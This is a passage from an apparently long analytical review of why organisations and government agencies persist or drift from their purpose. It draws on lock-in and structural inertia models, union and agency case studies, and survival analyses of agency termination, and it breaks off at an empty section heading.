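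In this example the two systems are equally good overall, so it hardly matters which wins. But a worse system can win if the two improve at different rates. Suppose all towns are alike, and system A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.5 with each adopter, while B is worth 8 but would gain 1. The first town picks A. The second then compares A at 10.5 with B, which is still at 8 because nobody has tried it, and so every town picks A. With more than four adopters B would have been better, and with a hundred it would have been worth 108 to A's 60. Yet no town made a mistake, because none could have gained by trying B alone.

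The example also shows how the cost of leaving A grows. At the start, subsidies totalling a little over 3, spread over the first three towns, would have established B. After a hundred adoptions of A, the next town would need a subsidy of more than 52 to choose B. Small subsidies at that stage achieve nothing, and a very large one may drive out A, which is a problem for a government that wants both systems to survive.

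Adopters can also benefit directly from one another. *Path Dependence*, an article in EH.net's encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of a track gauge, which is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it. But increasing returns do not always end in lock-in, and two competing systems may share the market if both eventually stop improving. Other technologies become costlier with use, as hydroelectric power does once engineers have dammed the best sites.

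Arthur supported the model with historical cases. Christopher Sholes arranged the QWERTY keyboard in 1873 to stop typewriter bars from jamming, and typists still use it although a rival layout of 1932 was reportedly 35% faster. In many of these cases, critics deny that the better technology lost. Historians can show that early events mattered, but they can't observe how good the losing option would have become with as many users as the winner.

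### Whether politics is harder to reverse

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that politics is especially prone to increasing returns. He uses "path dependence" narrowly, for processes in which each step along a path makes it harder to leave. An unemployment benefit, for example, has all the features that Arthur thought produced increasing returns. It costs a great deal to set up, clerks get better at running it, employers and unions fit their own arrangements around it, and people plan on the assumption that it will exist next year.

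Markets have these features too, but Pierson thinks political arrangements are harder to leave, for several reasons. People who want a different benefit system have to act together, and each would rather leave the work to others. The law binds even those who dislike the present system, so they cannot switch to another as customers could. Voters may also find it hard to tell whether the system or something else caused a bad result. Even when the fault is obvious, no competitor will drive a badly run tax office out of business, politicians may not look beyond the next election, and the rules for changing institutions usually favour the status quo.

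Pierson adds a source of lock-in that Arthur's model lacks. People who hold political authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, so a small advantage in power can grow into a large one. Arthur's towns chose the winning system because it had become the best available to them, whereas a group with political authority may impose an arrangement that the others would gladly abandon. Lock-in of this kind is much closer to what people fear from an iron cage.

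Pierson supports his claim that political organisations persist with the political scientist Theda Skocpol's figures on 58 American voluntary associations, each of which had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years, and 10 were still above it a century or more after their founding. Pierson finds this striking, but the other 30 had fallen below the threshold, although many remained large, and the sample excludes every association that never reached it. The figures also don't show whether an association survived through increasing returns or because its members still found it useful.

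The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that path dependence matters only if someone could have known at the time that another choice was better, and that markets usually correct the mistake in such cases. In the example of the towns, an investor who foresaw B's potential could pay the first few towns to adopt it and profit later. Pierson replies that markets cannot correct institutions this way, because nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital for a better tax office. He also thinks social scientists should explain an outcome even if nobody could have avoided it.

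His reply is convincing about investors, but governments, unlike investors, can order everyone to switch at once. Arthur's first illustration of lock-in was an island where drivers settle on one side of the road and no individual can safely switch. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right on a single day in 1967. Governments can therefore break a lock-in as well as create one, and whether they do so depends largely on whether the people in power benefit from the existing arrangement.

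### Survivors that are hard to change

Merton traced rigidity to officials' devotion to rules. In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed a theory of structural inertia in which rigidity can spread without any change in the officials. They argued that clients, funders and courts favour organisations that deliver the same quality every time (reliability) and can document and justify what they did (accountability). An organisation can manage this only if it reproduces its procedures from day to day, which makes them hard to change. Organisations with looser procedures fail more often, so the survivors are mostly rigid, even if nobody in them has a selfish motive.

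A population of 100 new offices might start out half adaptable and half rigid. If 10% of the adaptable offices close each year but only 5% of the rigid ones, because clients find the rigid ones more dependable, about 6 adaptable and 18 rigid offices remain after twenty years. The rigid share has risen from a half to three quarters, although no office has changed. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2004) derives more generally that, in a closed population of organisations, selection raises the median level of inertia over time, and does so more strongly where the organisations are intricate and opaque.

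By then, however, 76 of the 100 offices have closed, so an organisation that is very hard to change can still close fairly easily. The mechanism also depends on closures. If governments rarely close their agencies, selection has little effect, and the rigidity of old agencies needs another explanation.

*Age-Related Structural Inertia* (Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos, 2014) offers one possible explanation for why organisations change less as they age. It assumes that people resist changes to features they have lived with for a long time. Everyone in a new organisation is new. As the organisation ages, its members' typical length of service rises, even with steady turnover, and so does their resistance. Change then slows, which gives people still longer to get used to existing features.

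They tested the prediction on 61 biotechnology firms, measuring how far each firm's patent portfolio moved in a year by the categories of the earlier patents it cited. Each firm's portfolio tended to move more slowly as the firm aged, with most of the slowdown in its early years and little further slowdown after about age twenty. Some of this may come from the measure, since a large stock of old patents dilutes the effect of a new one, but the researchers controlled for the number of patents and got the same main result with other measures. A bigger problem is that patents are only indirect evidence of how a firm is organised. Young biotechnology firms are also very different from ministries.

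Inertia can eventually make an old organisation obsolete if the public's wants change faster than it can adapt, though high staff turnover may keep it quick enough to avoid this. Reform is also risky, because it disrupts the routines that made the organisation reliable.

### Age, size and reform

The three models lead to different expectations about which organisations will be hardest to alter.

| Model | Age | Size | Reform |
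|---|---|---|---|
| Budget-maximising office | Older offices spend carelessly if demand has grown or costs have fallen | Offices grow to as much as twice the efficient size | Works best when the sponsor knows the true costs or can turn to another supplier |
| Increasing returns | Years matter less than the number of adopters | A larger lead makes an arrangement harder to leave | Cheap at the start; later, people must move together |
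| Structural inertia | Older organisations change more slowly and may fail when needs shift | Larger organisations tend to be more complex and rigid | Risky; founding a replacement may be easier than converting the old organisation |

Age, the easiest of these to look up, may be the hardest to interpret. In the example of the 100 offices, the share that close each year falls from 7.5% to about 6.3% after two decades because the riskier offices have already closed, although no office has become safer. Closures could also become rarer because politicians gradually learn which agencies deserve to survive, as in a model by Daniel Carpenter and David Lewis.

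The models also explain different parts of the iron cage. In Niskanen's model, officials have interests that diverge from their office's purpose, and the governed find it hard to steer them because the officials conceal their costs. Dunleavy's officials also have such interests, but may satisfy them by giving work away. Arthur's model explains how an arrangement can outlast the conditions that once favoured it, and why its users cannot easily replace it, even if nobody has an interest in keeping it.

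Structural inertia best fits the claim that an institution constrains its own officials, since a director who sees what is wrong may still be unable to change the procedures. It also makes the organisation hard to steer, but not necessarily impossible to replace. Inertia counts against the claim that a bureaucracy works for whoever controls the top, because a rigid organisation will not quickly adopt a new leader's goals. None of the three models explains that claim, though Pierson's account of rulers who use their authority to gain more of it comes closest.

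Efficiency has a different role in each model. Niskanen's office can run every course at the lowest possible cost and still be twice the size it should be. In the inertia model, selection favors reliable offices, and an expensive office may be as reliable as a cheap one. Arthur's model is the only one in which good performance itself keeps people from switching, and the winning system outperforms its rival partly because it got the users who could have improved either one.

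## Case studies of organisations that drifted from their members or purpose

A researcher who studies one organisation closely can check what its leaders wanted and how they got it, whereas a formal modeller has to assume a motive, such as officials wanting larger budgets. The most famous of these case studies is Robert Michels's *Political Parties* (1911), which took as its main case the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), to which Michels belonged from 1902 to 1907. The SPD had strong reasons to stay democratic, since it campaigned for equal voting rights. According to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), it was also the first socialist party in the world to reach a million members.

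### How the Social Democrats came to depend on their leaders

In *Oligarchy*, an extract from that book, Michels begins by arguing that workers have to organise because a single worker is defenceless against an employer. But ten thousand members cannot meet regularly in one place, and no speaker could make himself heard if they did. Nor can they all look into every quarrel between two members. They therefore choose delegates.

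At first, members keep these delegates under tight control. Italian farm workers required the chief of their league to win four-fifths of the vote and to get written authority signed by every member before negotiating wages. They opened the accounts to everyone, partly so that any member could learn enough to take over. Some early English unions chose their delegates by lot. These methods fell out of use as the work became harder, because a lottery does not select for knowledge of labour law. From 1906 the SPD ran a school in Berlin for party and union officials. Of 141 students, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found posts in it immediately after the course, and 40 had to return to manual work.

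Trained leaders are hard to replace. They learn about taxation and foreign policy, and in parliament they learn how to word a motion or steer a hostile meeting, while the members are busy with their own jobs. Michels thought a delegate who had held office for some time came to regard it as his property and would threaten to resign if anyone crossed him. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a dispute with the party's rank and file over a general strike that the deputies had rejected. Voters re-elected all but three. Michels saw the resignations as a way of forcing the members to submit. But the deputies had also put the dispute to a larger public, since many more people voted for socialist parties than joined them.

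Michels called indispensability the leader's main source of power. Weber objected to inferring power from indispensability, but his objection is weaker here because a few well-known deputies can withhold their work far more easily than thousands of clerks can.

The members also gave up control willingly. Michels estimated that between a tenth and a thirtieth of a party's voters enrolled as members. Fewer still attended meetings, and an executive of half a dozen people held most of the power. He thought the majority was "really delighted" to find people to look after its affairs. He saw the same tendency in every country, but believed that Prussian drill had made Germans especially obedient. That weakens his case a little, because the SPD is a poorer guide to organisations elsewhere if German obedience explains much of what happened in it.

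As the party acquired staff, funds and newspapers, it had more to lose from a clash with the state, and Michels thought this made it more cautious. He noted that even the radicals accepted the decline of democracy inside the party. They reasoned that socialism could come only through organisation, so democracy should give way if it conflicted with organisation. By the same reasoning, an attempt at revolution might be too dangerous, because it could destroy the organisation meant to carry it out. This resembles Merton's goal displacement, except that these socialists arrived at it through argument rather than habit.

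### Control and goals

Michels summed up his law as "Who says organisation, says oligarchy", but it combines the claim that a few leaders come to monopolise control with the claim that their goals then diverge from those of the members. Either can be true without the other. A small group could run a union for decades and do exactly what the members want, and leaders who face a hard election every year might still care mainly about the union's survival.

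Michels's evidence for the leaders' monopoly is much better than his evidence that their goals diverged from the members'. To show the divergence, he would have needed to know what the members wanted. Many may have joined for higher wages rather than revolution, in which case the cautious leaders represented them well. Jacobin accepts that professional functionaries tend to dominate large parties, and that workers who become full-time politicians usually stop being working class. This gives the leaders a motive to protect the party that pays them, but doesn't prove that they acted on it.

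*The Iron Law of Oligarchy* reprints the closing passages of Michels's book, in which he compared democratic movements to waves that keep breaking on the same shoal. New accusers denounce the old leaders as traitors, win power and become like them. This makes the law difficult to refute, because its defenders can answer any example of a democratic organisation by saying that its leaders have not had enough time to become oligarchs.

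### The Tennessee Valley Authority and its local allies

The United States Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 as a public corporation outside any government department. Its task was to control floods, generate electricity and improve farming in a region where incomes were about half the national average. David Lilienthal, its chairman, described it as a model of government in which local people took an active part. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the agency during the Second World War, and in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) he described what it gave up to gain this local support.

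The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) left much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their county agents, who had close ties to the better-off farmers. In return, these groups defended the agency against its political enemies. Their allies inside the TVA then began to influence other decisions. The agency bought less public land around its reservoirs than it had planned, and it kept its distance from federal bodies that helped poor tenant farmers or competed with the colleges. Philip Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation brings outside groups into its decision-making to ward off a threat to its stability or existence. He distinguished the quiet sharing of power with the colleges from the public participation of farmers' associations, which shared the work but had little say over policy.

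Unlike the usual unresponsive institution, the TVA responded closely to some of the people it served. Tenant farmers lost out because they had less to offer an agency that needed allies. A survey of local satisfaction might have missed the problem completely if it had reached mainly landowners.

The TVA also gave up much less control over its dams than over its farm programme. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* describes an agency that chose even its entry-level labourers by aptitude test, kept unusually good accounts and built with its own staff instead of contractors. Lilienthal played down this central discipline. He stressed local participation partly to protect the TVA's independence when the interior secretary, Harold Ickes, wanted to take over its work. The farm programme Selznick studied may therefore show an agency sacrificing a less important task to protect its main one.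 This protection later harmed the agency, according to Asterisk, because its engineers came to believe that it succeeded through improvisation. By the 1970s its nuclear reactors were far over budget and had serious safety violations.

*TVA and the Grass Roots* attributes the concessions to the agency's need to survive. *Power Plays*, a later history that re-examines Selznick's book, puts more weight on the political conflicts of the New Deal, Roosevelt's reform programme of the 1930s. If that emphasis is right, the TVA's concessions may be better evidence of its opponents' strength than of a general tendency in organisations. Selznick's account would still describe how the agency made them.

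### A charity after its disease was beaten

Franklin Roosevelt, who had caught polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. It collected small donations from millions of people and later took the name March of Dimes. By 1954, PBS reports, it was receiving nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although polio was a smaller threat to public health than tuberculosis or heart disease. In April 1955 the organisers of a large trial announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked. Reporters asked the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, what it would do next, and he said it was considering mental health. It eventually chose arthritis and birth defects. *The March of Dimes Foundation* dates the shift towards birth defects to the 1960s.

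David Sills, a researcher at Columbia University, had been studying the foundation's volunteers. *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, published in e-Volunteerism, recounts that the foundation had to ask what would happen to the volunteers' energy and devotion once they had done their job. Sills called replacing achieved aims with new ones a "succession of goals". He published *The Volunteers* in 1957, before the foundation announced its new cause, so he couldn't fit his explanation to the outcome. He thought the foundation was well placed to take up another cause because it had committed volunteers and a national office that could direct its local chapters.

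The foundation clearly outlived its original purpose, and its leaders looked for a new task. But donations were voluntary, so donors could have stopped giving if they had thought the new cause pointless. Closing the foundation would also have broken up a fund-raising network that another charity might have needed years to rebuild. Whether the public lost by its survival depends on where the money would otherwise have gone, perhaps to heart disease or perhaps to no charity at all.

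### Printers who could vote their leaders out

The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset became interested in Michels as a student involved in socialist politics. Lipset (1988) recalls that movements for democracy often seemed to work against it once they had power, and that Michels offered the best explanation he found. The International Typographical Union (ITU), the printers' union in North America, seemed to contradict that explanation. Lipset wrote a paper about it for Merton's course in 1943 and later studied it with Martin Trow and James Coleman. They published *Union Democracy* in 1956.

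The ITU had two permanent parties that competed for its offices. One step in Michels's argument was that members kept their leaders because nobody else had the necessary experience. But an organised opposition trains replacements, so dissatisfied printers could vote for people who already knew how to run the union.

To find out what kept this system going, the researchers surveyed printers in New York in the early 1950s. They sampled whole workshops rather than individuals so they could compare similar men in large and small shops. The basic sample had 434 men, and the team also interviewed shop chairmen and the leaders of both local parties. They concluded that several conditions together sustained the system. Printers were skilled and well educated, and they spent much of their free time with other printers, so they heard about union politics from one another. Local branches had enough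 independence to give an opposition a base. Officials earned little more than members, so losing an election did not ruin them.

It is unclear which of these conditions mattered most. AcaWiki's *Union democracy* points out that the book relies almost entirely on comparing two variables at a time, which cannot separate the effect of education from that of, say, independent branches. *Union Democracy Reexamined* (Levi, Olson and colleagues, 2008) cites Kay Stratton's study of the ITU some thirty years later, which found that it too had drifted towards oligarchy. The paper adds that the union seems to have lost its democratic fervour even before the printing trade collapsed.

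### A union with one president for forty years

Levi and colleagues studied another exception, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which represents dockworkers on the American west coast. Its 1937 constitution gave members a direct vote on contracts, strikes and national officers, and let 15% of them force a recall vote on an officer. Officers' pay stayed in line with members' pay. Defeated officers customarily went back to the docks, as one president did after losing in 2000.

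The ILWU would fail the standard of *Union Democracy*, which required organised parties. Harry Bridges led the union from its foundation until 1977 and faced an opponent in only two of his nineteen elections. Yet the members often overruled him. In 1950 he wanted to stay in an international federation of left-wing unions, but the union's delegates voted 63 to 9 to leave. In 1971 the dockworkers rejected an employers' plan and went on strike against his advice. The strike lasted 134 days and did not win the terms they wanted. These members could steer their union without replacing its leader, but because they repeatedly supported Bridges, it is hard to know how easily they could have removed him.

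The researchers attribute this partly to the hiring hall, where the union shared out work and dockers talked politics every day. Turnout figures are consistent with that explanation. About 45% of dockworkers usually voted for president between 1945 and 2000, though 78.5% did in 1977, when Bridges's successor was elected. The union's other members, who included hotel and cannery workers without a common workplace, voted less. However, newer dockworkers on the union's "B-list" could vote on contracts but not for officers, and casual workers could not vote at all.

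Unlike the printers, the dockers of the 1930s were neither highly educated nor considered highly skilled, so a union can be democratic without an educated membership. Both unions had independent branches, modest pay differences and members who mixed outside work, and these conditions remain plausible explanations for their democracy. But two cases can't establish that the conditions are sufficient, since some oligarchic unions may have had them too.

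### Unions that changed direction

In *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, Voss and Sherman (2000) examined American unions that had grown conservative and then returned to organising new workers and confronting employers. They traced the most thorough changes to a crisis that brought in new local leaders, staff with experience in other social movements, and pressure from national headquarters. The Scholars Strategy Network (2013), in a summary of the research, calls the shift difficult but possible.

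This is good evidence against the claim that an organisation's goals can only become more cautious. It is weaker evidence against the claim about control, because an energetic headquarters can push a branch into action without giving its members more power. Levi and colleagues make a similar criticism and suggest there are two iron laws, one about oligarchy and one about bureaucratic rigidity. They think the dockworkers escaped both, because members who could punish their leaders for a bad contract were more willing to follow them into a strike. *Democracy, Militancy, and Union Revitalization, The DeMReV Model of Union Renewal* (2018) also treats democracy as part of the remedy, but warns that entrenched leaders tend to oppose such efforts.

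In the United Auto Workers, one caucus held power for more than seventy years. A 2020 settlement with the Department of Justice, which ended a wide-ranging criminal complaint, led to a referendum on whether members should elect the top officers directly. According to ZNetwork's *No Union Democracy, No Union Revitalization*, 64% voted in favour, and the members promptly removed the caucus from power. The change required an outside prosecutor, but its speed suggests that the voting rules had protected the old leaders more than the members' passivity had. Michels would probably have asked how the new leaders behaved after ten years.

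Critics of the iron law also disagree with its supporters about what counts as democracy. Levi and colleagues report that studies of American and British unions found that sitting officers rarely lost elections, which many researchers took as proof of oligarchy. The economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff judged in 1984 that democracy in American unions was healthy, since federal law required fair elections. Election results alone do not show whether officers keep winning because they are popular or because they control the union newspaper.

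### What one organisation can prove

A close study of one case can show a mechanism at work. Selznick could trace a concession from the colleges' allies to a change in land policy, a link that a table of agency lifespans would not show. A single case can also refute a law that allows no exceptions. One printers' union with competitive elections disproves the claim that every large organisation must be an oligarchy, even if the union changes later.

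A single case can't show how common a pattern is. Michels chose a party he had left, and Lipset chose the ITU because it was unusual, so neither case was picked at random. Researchers are also less likely to study charities that closed quietly after achieving their aims than ones that survived and became famous.

Choosing cases by their outcome can make a harmless feature look like a cause. Suppose 80 of 100 associations have paid leaders and 20 have volunteers, and half of each kind drift away from their members. A researcher who studies only the 50 that drifted will find that 40 had paid leaders, and may well blame the pay. But 40 of the 50 that did not drift also had paid leaders, which the researcher can discover only by studying both groups. A researcher who studies only democratic unions can make the same mistake by crediting their success to whatever they have in common.

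### Michels's law on 683 wikis

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested the iron law on many organisations at once without first sorting them into democratic and undemocratic ones. They used wikis, websites such as Wikipedia that volunteers write and edit together. The company Wikia hosted all the wikis in the study, on subjects from video games to the city of Seattle. From 76,473 wikis, Shaw and Hill took the 1% with the most contributors, because most of the others were too small to have much of a government. After dropping those with faulty data, they had 683 wikis, with a record of every edit up to April 2010.

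Wikis are an interesting test because Michels's practical reasons for oligarchy hardly apply to them. Members don't need to hire a hall to meet. A wiki can have any number of administrators (users who can delete pages and block others), and appointing one requires no resources. The median wiki in the sample had 7 administrators and 218 contributors.

Shaw and Hill divided the records into 146,858 weeks of activity and tested three hypotheses, the first two about control and the third about diverging goals. The models use natural logarithms, so the results are easiest to state by comparing a wiki with one that has about 2.7 times as many accounts and is otherwise alike.

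| Hypothesis: as a wiki grows... | Measure | With 2.7 times as many accounts |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes less likely to add administrators | Whether it gained one that week | Odds 0.81 times as high |
| Administrators do more of the governing | Their edits to policy pages, given the total number of such edits | About 2.5% more |
| Administrators overrule experienced contributors more often | Their reverts of these contributors' edits, given the number of edits by experienced contributors | About 4.6% more |

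All three results support Michels, but the last two effects are small. The article's text overstates them, reporting that a 1% increase in accounts goes with 3% more policy edits by administrators and 5% more reverts. Its coefficients of 0.025 and 0.045 imply that doubling the number of accounts adds only about 1.7% and 3.2%, respectively. Shaw and Hill concede that for a typical wiki these effects amount to fractions of an edit per week, but they add that a single revert can discourage a volunteer, so small numbers might still matter.

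The model of new administrator appointments compares wikis that are equally busy now but have accumulated different numbers of people over the years, because it holds current activity constant and counts the accounts of everyone who has ever contributed while registered. If a wiki's accounts, pages, weekly contributors and weekly edits all grew 2.7-fold, while its age and number of administrators stayed the same, the coefficients imply that the odds of a new appointment would be about 15% higher. Growing wikis may therefore keep appointing administrators, but far too slowly to keep up with their membership. Seattle's wiki, a more extreme case, added no administrators after late 2005, although its number of contributors kept increasing until 2010.

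Other checks support the finding about control. Edits to policy pages by non-administrators did not increase with wiki size, and slightly fewer people took part in writing policy. Results were similar among the 300 largest and the 100 largest wikis.

The evidence on goals is much more doubtful. The study defines a revert as an edit that restores a page to exactly its previous state. To exclude vandalism, Shaw and Hill counted only reverts of contributors with at least five surviving edits and no more than a quarter of their edits undone. They reasoned that if an administrator undoes such a person's honest work, the two disagree about what the site should contain. But the contributor may simply have got a date wrong, or broken a style rule that most members support. Michels claimed that leaders put the organisation's survival ahead of its members' aims, which is very different from even a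 real disagreement about a page on *Star Wars*. A comparison with ordinary members would have helped, since they may also revert one another more as a wiki grows, but the published checks include one only for policy edits.

Piotr Konieczny's earlier study of Wikipedia found that the site resisted oligarchy. Researchers have not settled how far the wiki results extend to other online projects. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) treats the question as unresolved for open-source software. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), a study of the discussion site Reddit, cites the wiki study as evidence of centralisation but stresses that online communities take very little to start and that members are free to leave. Contributors who resent their administrators could copy a Wikia site's text, which has a free licence, and start again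 elsewhere. They would still have to persuade readers and other editors to follow, and as in Arthur's model, each would have little reason to move first.

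## How long agencies and other institutions last

Researchers can avoid the bias towards famous survivors by listing every organisation founded in a given period and following each one until it ends or the records stop. Since about 2000, political scientists have done this for more than a thousand American and British agencies, using statistical methods common in medical research.

### Agencies that have not ended yet

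Suppose a government founded ten agencies at different times, and a researcher's records stop in 2020. By then, five agencies had closed, at ages 2, 5, 5, 8 and 12 years. The other five were still open, at ages 4, 7, 10, 20 and 30.

The five closed agencies lasted 6.4 years on average, but that figure leaves out the agencies that have lasted longest. Counting the open agencies as if they had closed in 2020 raises the average to 10.3 years. This is still too low, because the 30-year-old agency might last another century. Statisticians call the open agencies censored, meaning that their full lifetimes are unknown but exceed their present ages.

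Survival analysis uses each agency for as long as the records cover it. All ten reached age 2, when one closed, so 90% survived beyond that age. Of the remaining nine, one is still open but only 4 years old, so eight have records up to age 5. Two of those eight closed then, so the chance of surviving beyond age 5 is 90% times six eighths, or 67.5%. The same calculation gives 54% for age 8 and 36% for age 12.

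The hazard rate is the chance that an agency ends in a given year, given that it has survived until then. At age 5 it is 25%, because two of the eight agencies that reached that age closed then. The ten agencies were open for a combined 103 years, so the average over all ages is 4.9 closures per hundred agency-years.

A sample that leaves out agencies that closed early will make agencies seem to last longer than they do. Imagine that 100 agencies opened in 1900. Half were makeshift and closed within ten years. The other half were sturdy, and only five of them closed between 1923 and 1973. A researcher who starts with the 50 agencies still open in 1923 will report that 10% of agencies close within half a century, but 55 of the original 100 had closed by 1973.

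### Kaufman's survivors

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, examined the common opinion that government agencies hardly ever die by comparing the American federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, report that 15% of the 1923 agencies had disappeared by 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, describes the same study as finding 27 terminations among 421 agencies, or 6%. If those 27 were 15% of the 1923 agencies, there were about 180 agencies in 1923. The total of 421 probably also includes agencies founded after 1923 that were still open in 1973.

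Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". An agency founded in 1933 and closed in 1943, for example, would appear on neither of his lists. He also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, and these may be safer than independent commissions. Many of them performed core functions of the state. His 15% figure therefore describes agencies that had mostly proved durable before he began counting.

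The agencies of Roosevelt's New Deal show how much such a comparison can miss. Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal organisations founded between 1933 and 1936. Just over half lasted no longer than 12 years, so they were gone long before 1973. But 20 survived for at least 50 years, and 16 still existed in 2007. Few closed between 12 and 50 years after they were founded.

### What happens when the other party wins

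Lewis studied agencies created between 1946 and 1997, whether or not they survived. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies had ended. He gives this as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%, which appears in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017), a review of twelve studies, repeats the 62%.

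Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes of agencies ending. Opponents who fail to prevent an agency's creation may be able to abolish it when they win power. For example, the Bureau of Agricultural Economics had annoyed members of Congress with its predictions of cotton prices, and President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished it soon after the Republicans returned to the White House. An agency's risk of ending at any given time was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it began. The risk was also about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

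The risk of termination was greatest when one party had founded an agency while in full control and the other party later gained full control. Lewis puts the combined increase in risk at 236%, apparently by adding the separate percentages. But the effects multiply in this kind of model, so his coefficients imply a hazard rate nearly five times as high as under divided government with no change of party.

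Party hostility can't be the whole explanation, though. A Democratic president and Congress closed 83% of the New Deal agencies that ended, although Democrats had also founded them. Lewis himself found that agencies ended at about two and a half times the peacetime rate during wars, when presidents reshuffle agencies to mobilise the country.

### Politicians who learn from rare failures

The American economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die". He reasoned that an agency's ties with the groups it serves grow stronger over time. If so, the risk of closure should be highest at the start and fall steadily. In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Carpenter and Lewis predicted a different pattern.

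In their model, politicians can't tell in advance whether a new agency will be any good. It may bungle its work (a failure) or act against their wishes (a defection). Politicians notice either only occasionally, because newspapers seldom report on an agency's routine work. Carpenter and Lewis therefore treat failures and defections as rare, random events that occur at a fixed rate for each agency. Politicians know the average rate for all agencies but have to learn a new agency's rate by watching it.

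The politicians keep a running score for the agency, S(t) = Z(t) − λt, where Z(t) is the total cost of its failures and defections up to age t and λ is what an average agency costs per year. They close the agency when its score first passes a threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of closure, because closing an agency is practically irreversible and another year might show that it had merely been unlucky.

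Suppose an average agency costs its politicians 1 unit a year, and they close an agency when its score, its total cost minus the average for its age, reaches 6. A bad agency that costs 2 a year will reach that threshold at about age 6, when it has cost 12 instead of 6. A big scandal could close it sooner. A good agency that costs only 0.5 a year will have a score of about −5 by age 10, and politicians will close it then only after a disaster that costs more than 11.

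The hazard rate thus starts at zero, when politicians have learned nothing yet. It rises as they identify the bad agencies. It then falls back towards zero because most of the survivors are good, and some agencies never close.

Carpenter and Lewis tested this on the earlier data, excluding temporary agencies and a few others. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227 had ended. The risk of ending peaked about five years after creation and then declined unevenly. It rose again at 28 years, but few agencies were old enough to contribute to that estimate. When they fitted a curve that could either fall steadily or rise and then fall, the best fit rose and then fell. They also allowed for changes of party, so the arrival of hostile politicians does not fully explain the peak.

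This contradicts Downs about an agency's first few years, but after that the risk of closure mostly falls with age, as he expected. The peak could be due to politicians learning, but Carpenter and Lewis mention another possible explanation. An agency's founders may protect it at first and then lose power, after which the agencies that survive find new allies. Checking whether closures come soon after visible failures, as the learning model predicts, could help tell these explanations apart, but Carpenter and Lewis did not test this.

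They did find that agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was high. Closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay and moving programmes elsewhere, although politicians often promise savings. According to Kuipers and colleagues, a later study by Park found no significant effect.

### Whether poor performers close

The British evidence is harder to reconcile with the idea that politicians close bad agencies. James and colleagues (2015), in *The Politics of Agency Death*, studied data from 1989 to 2012 on the executive agencies that carry out much of the British government's work. An agency that performed badly against its targets was no more likely to close than one that performed well. The agencies that replaced the closed ones did no better. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when media attention was heavy.

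The finding about targets counts against the idea that efficiency protects institutions, at least when the targets are the measure of efficiency. But the politicians in the learning model react to visible disasters, and targets mostly cover routine work. A passport office might meet its target for average waiting times and still cause a scandal by leaving a few thousand families without passports in August. The effect of media attention suggests that ministers respond to publicity, whether or not they respond to targets.

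Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, examined 723 British bodies that work at arm's length from ministers, such as regulators and grant-giving councils. Between 1985 and 2008, closures were more likely under right-wing governments and when public debt was high. A change of governing party made no difference, unlike in the United States.

Regulators lasted longer than the other bodies. Greasley and Hanretty expected this, because a government that closes an energy regulator may frighten investors who relied on official promises about prices. The founders of such a body therefore want it to be hard to close. Its durability comes from the promise it represents, rather than from the interest Weber's officials have in keeping their posts.

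### Changing the mission and crowding the field

The theory of structural inertia predicts that organisations that keep their procedures will outlast those that change, but most writers on public administration have assumed that agencies must adapt to survive. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, tested both views on 142 American federal agencies outside the cabinet departments, 74 of which ended between 1933 and 2011. They measured adaptation by changes in the mission statement that each agency supplies every year for an official manual. Forty-two agencies never changed their statement, and thirteen changed it at least 20 times.

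Overall, whether an agency changed its mission made no clear difference to how long it lasted, but the timing of a change seemed to matter. Agencies that changed their mission two years before a new law about them had about four times the usual hazard rate, while those that changed it two years after had about an eighth. Boin and colleagues suggest that an agency does best to wait for orders before changing its mission.

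The evidence does not fully support this advice. Officials may rewrite a mission because they already see hostile legislation coming, in which case the threat led to the new mission. The protective effect also rests on only about 60 of the 4,885 agency-years in the data, those with a change of mission two years after a law. At the average rate of 1.5 closures per hundred agency-years, only about one closure would be expected among them even if changing the mission gave no protection.

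In *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, a later study of the same agencies, van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018) asked whether agencies crowd one another out as they compete for money and political support. The estimated risk of closure fell as the number of agencies grew to 66, then rose as it grew further. If this is right, growth in the number of agencies partly limits itself.

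But the number of agencies ranged only from 47 to 75, and from 1973 until the data end in 2011 it never fell below 66. This makes it hard to separate the effect of crowding from other changes in American government around 1973. The estimate behind the rise is also less than twice its standard error, so the turning point is uncertain. The finding about age is more convincing. Agencies aged three to nine had more than three times the hazard rate of younger ones, which fits the peak that Carpenter and Lewis found, although the two sets of agencies overlap.

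### What counts as an ending

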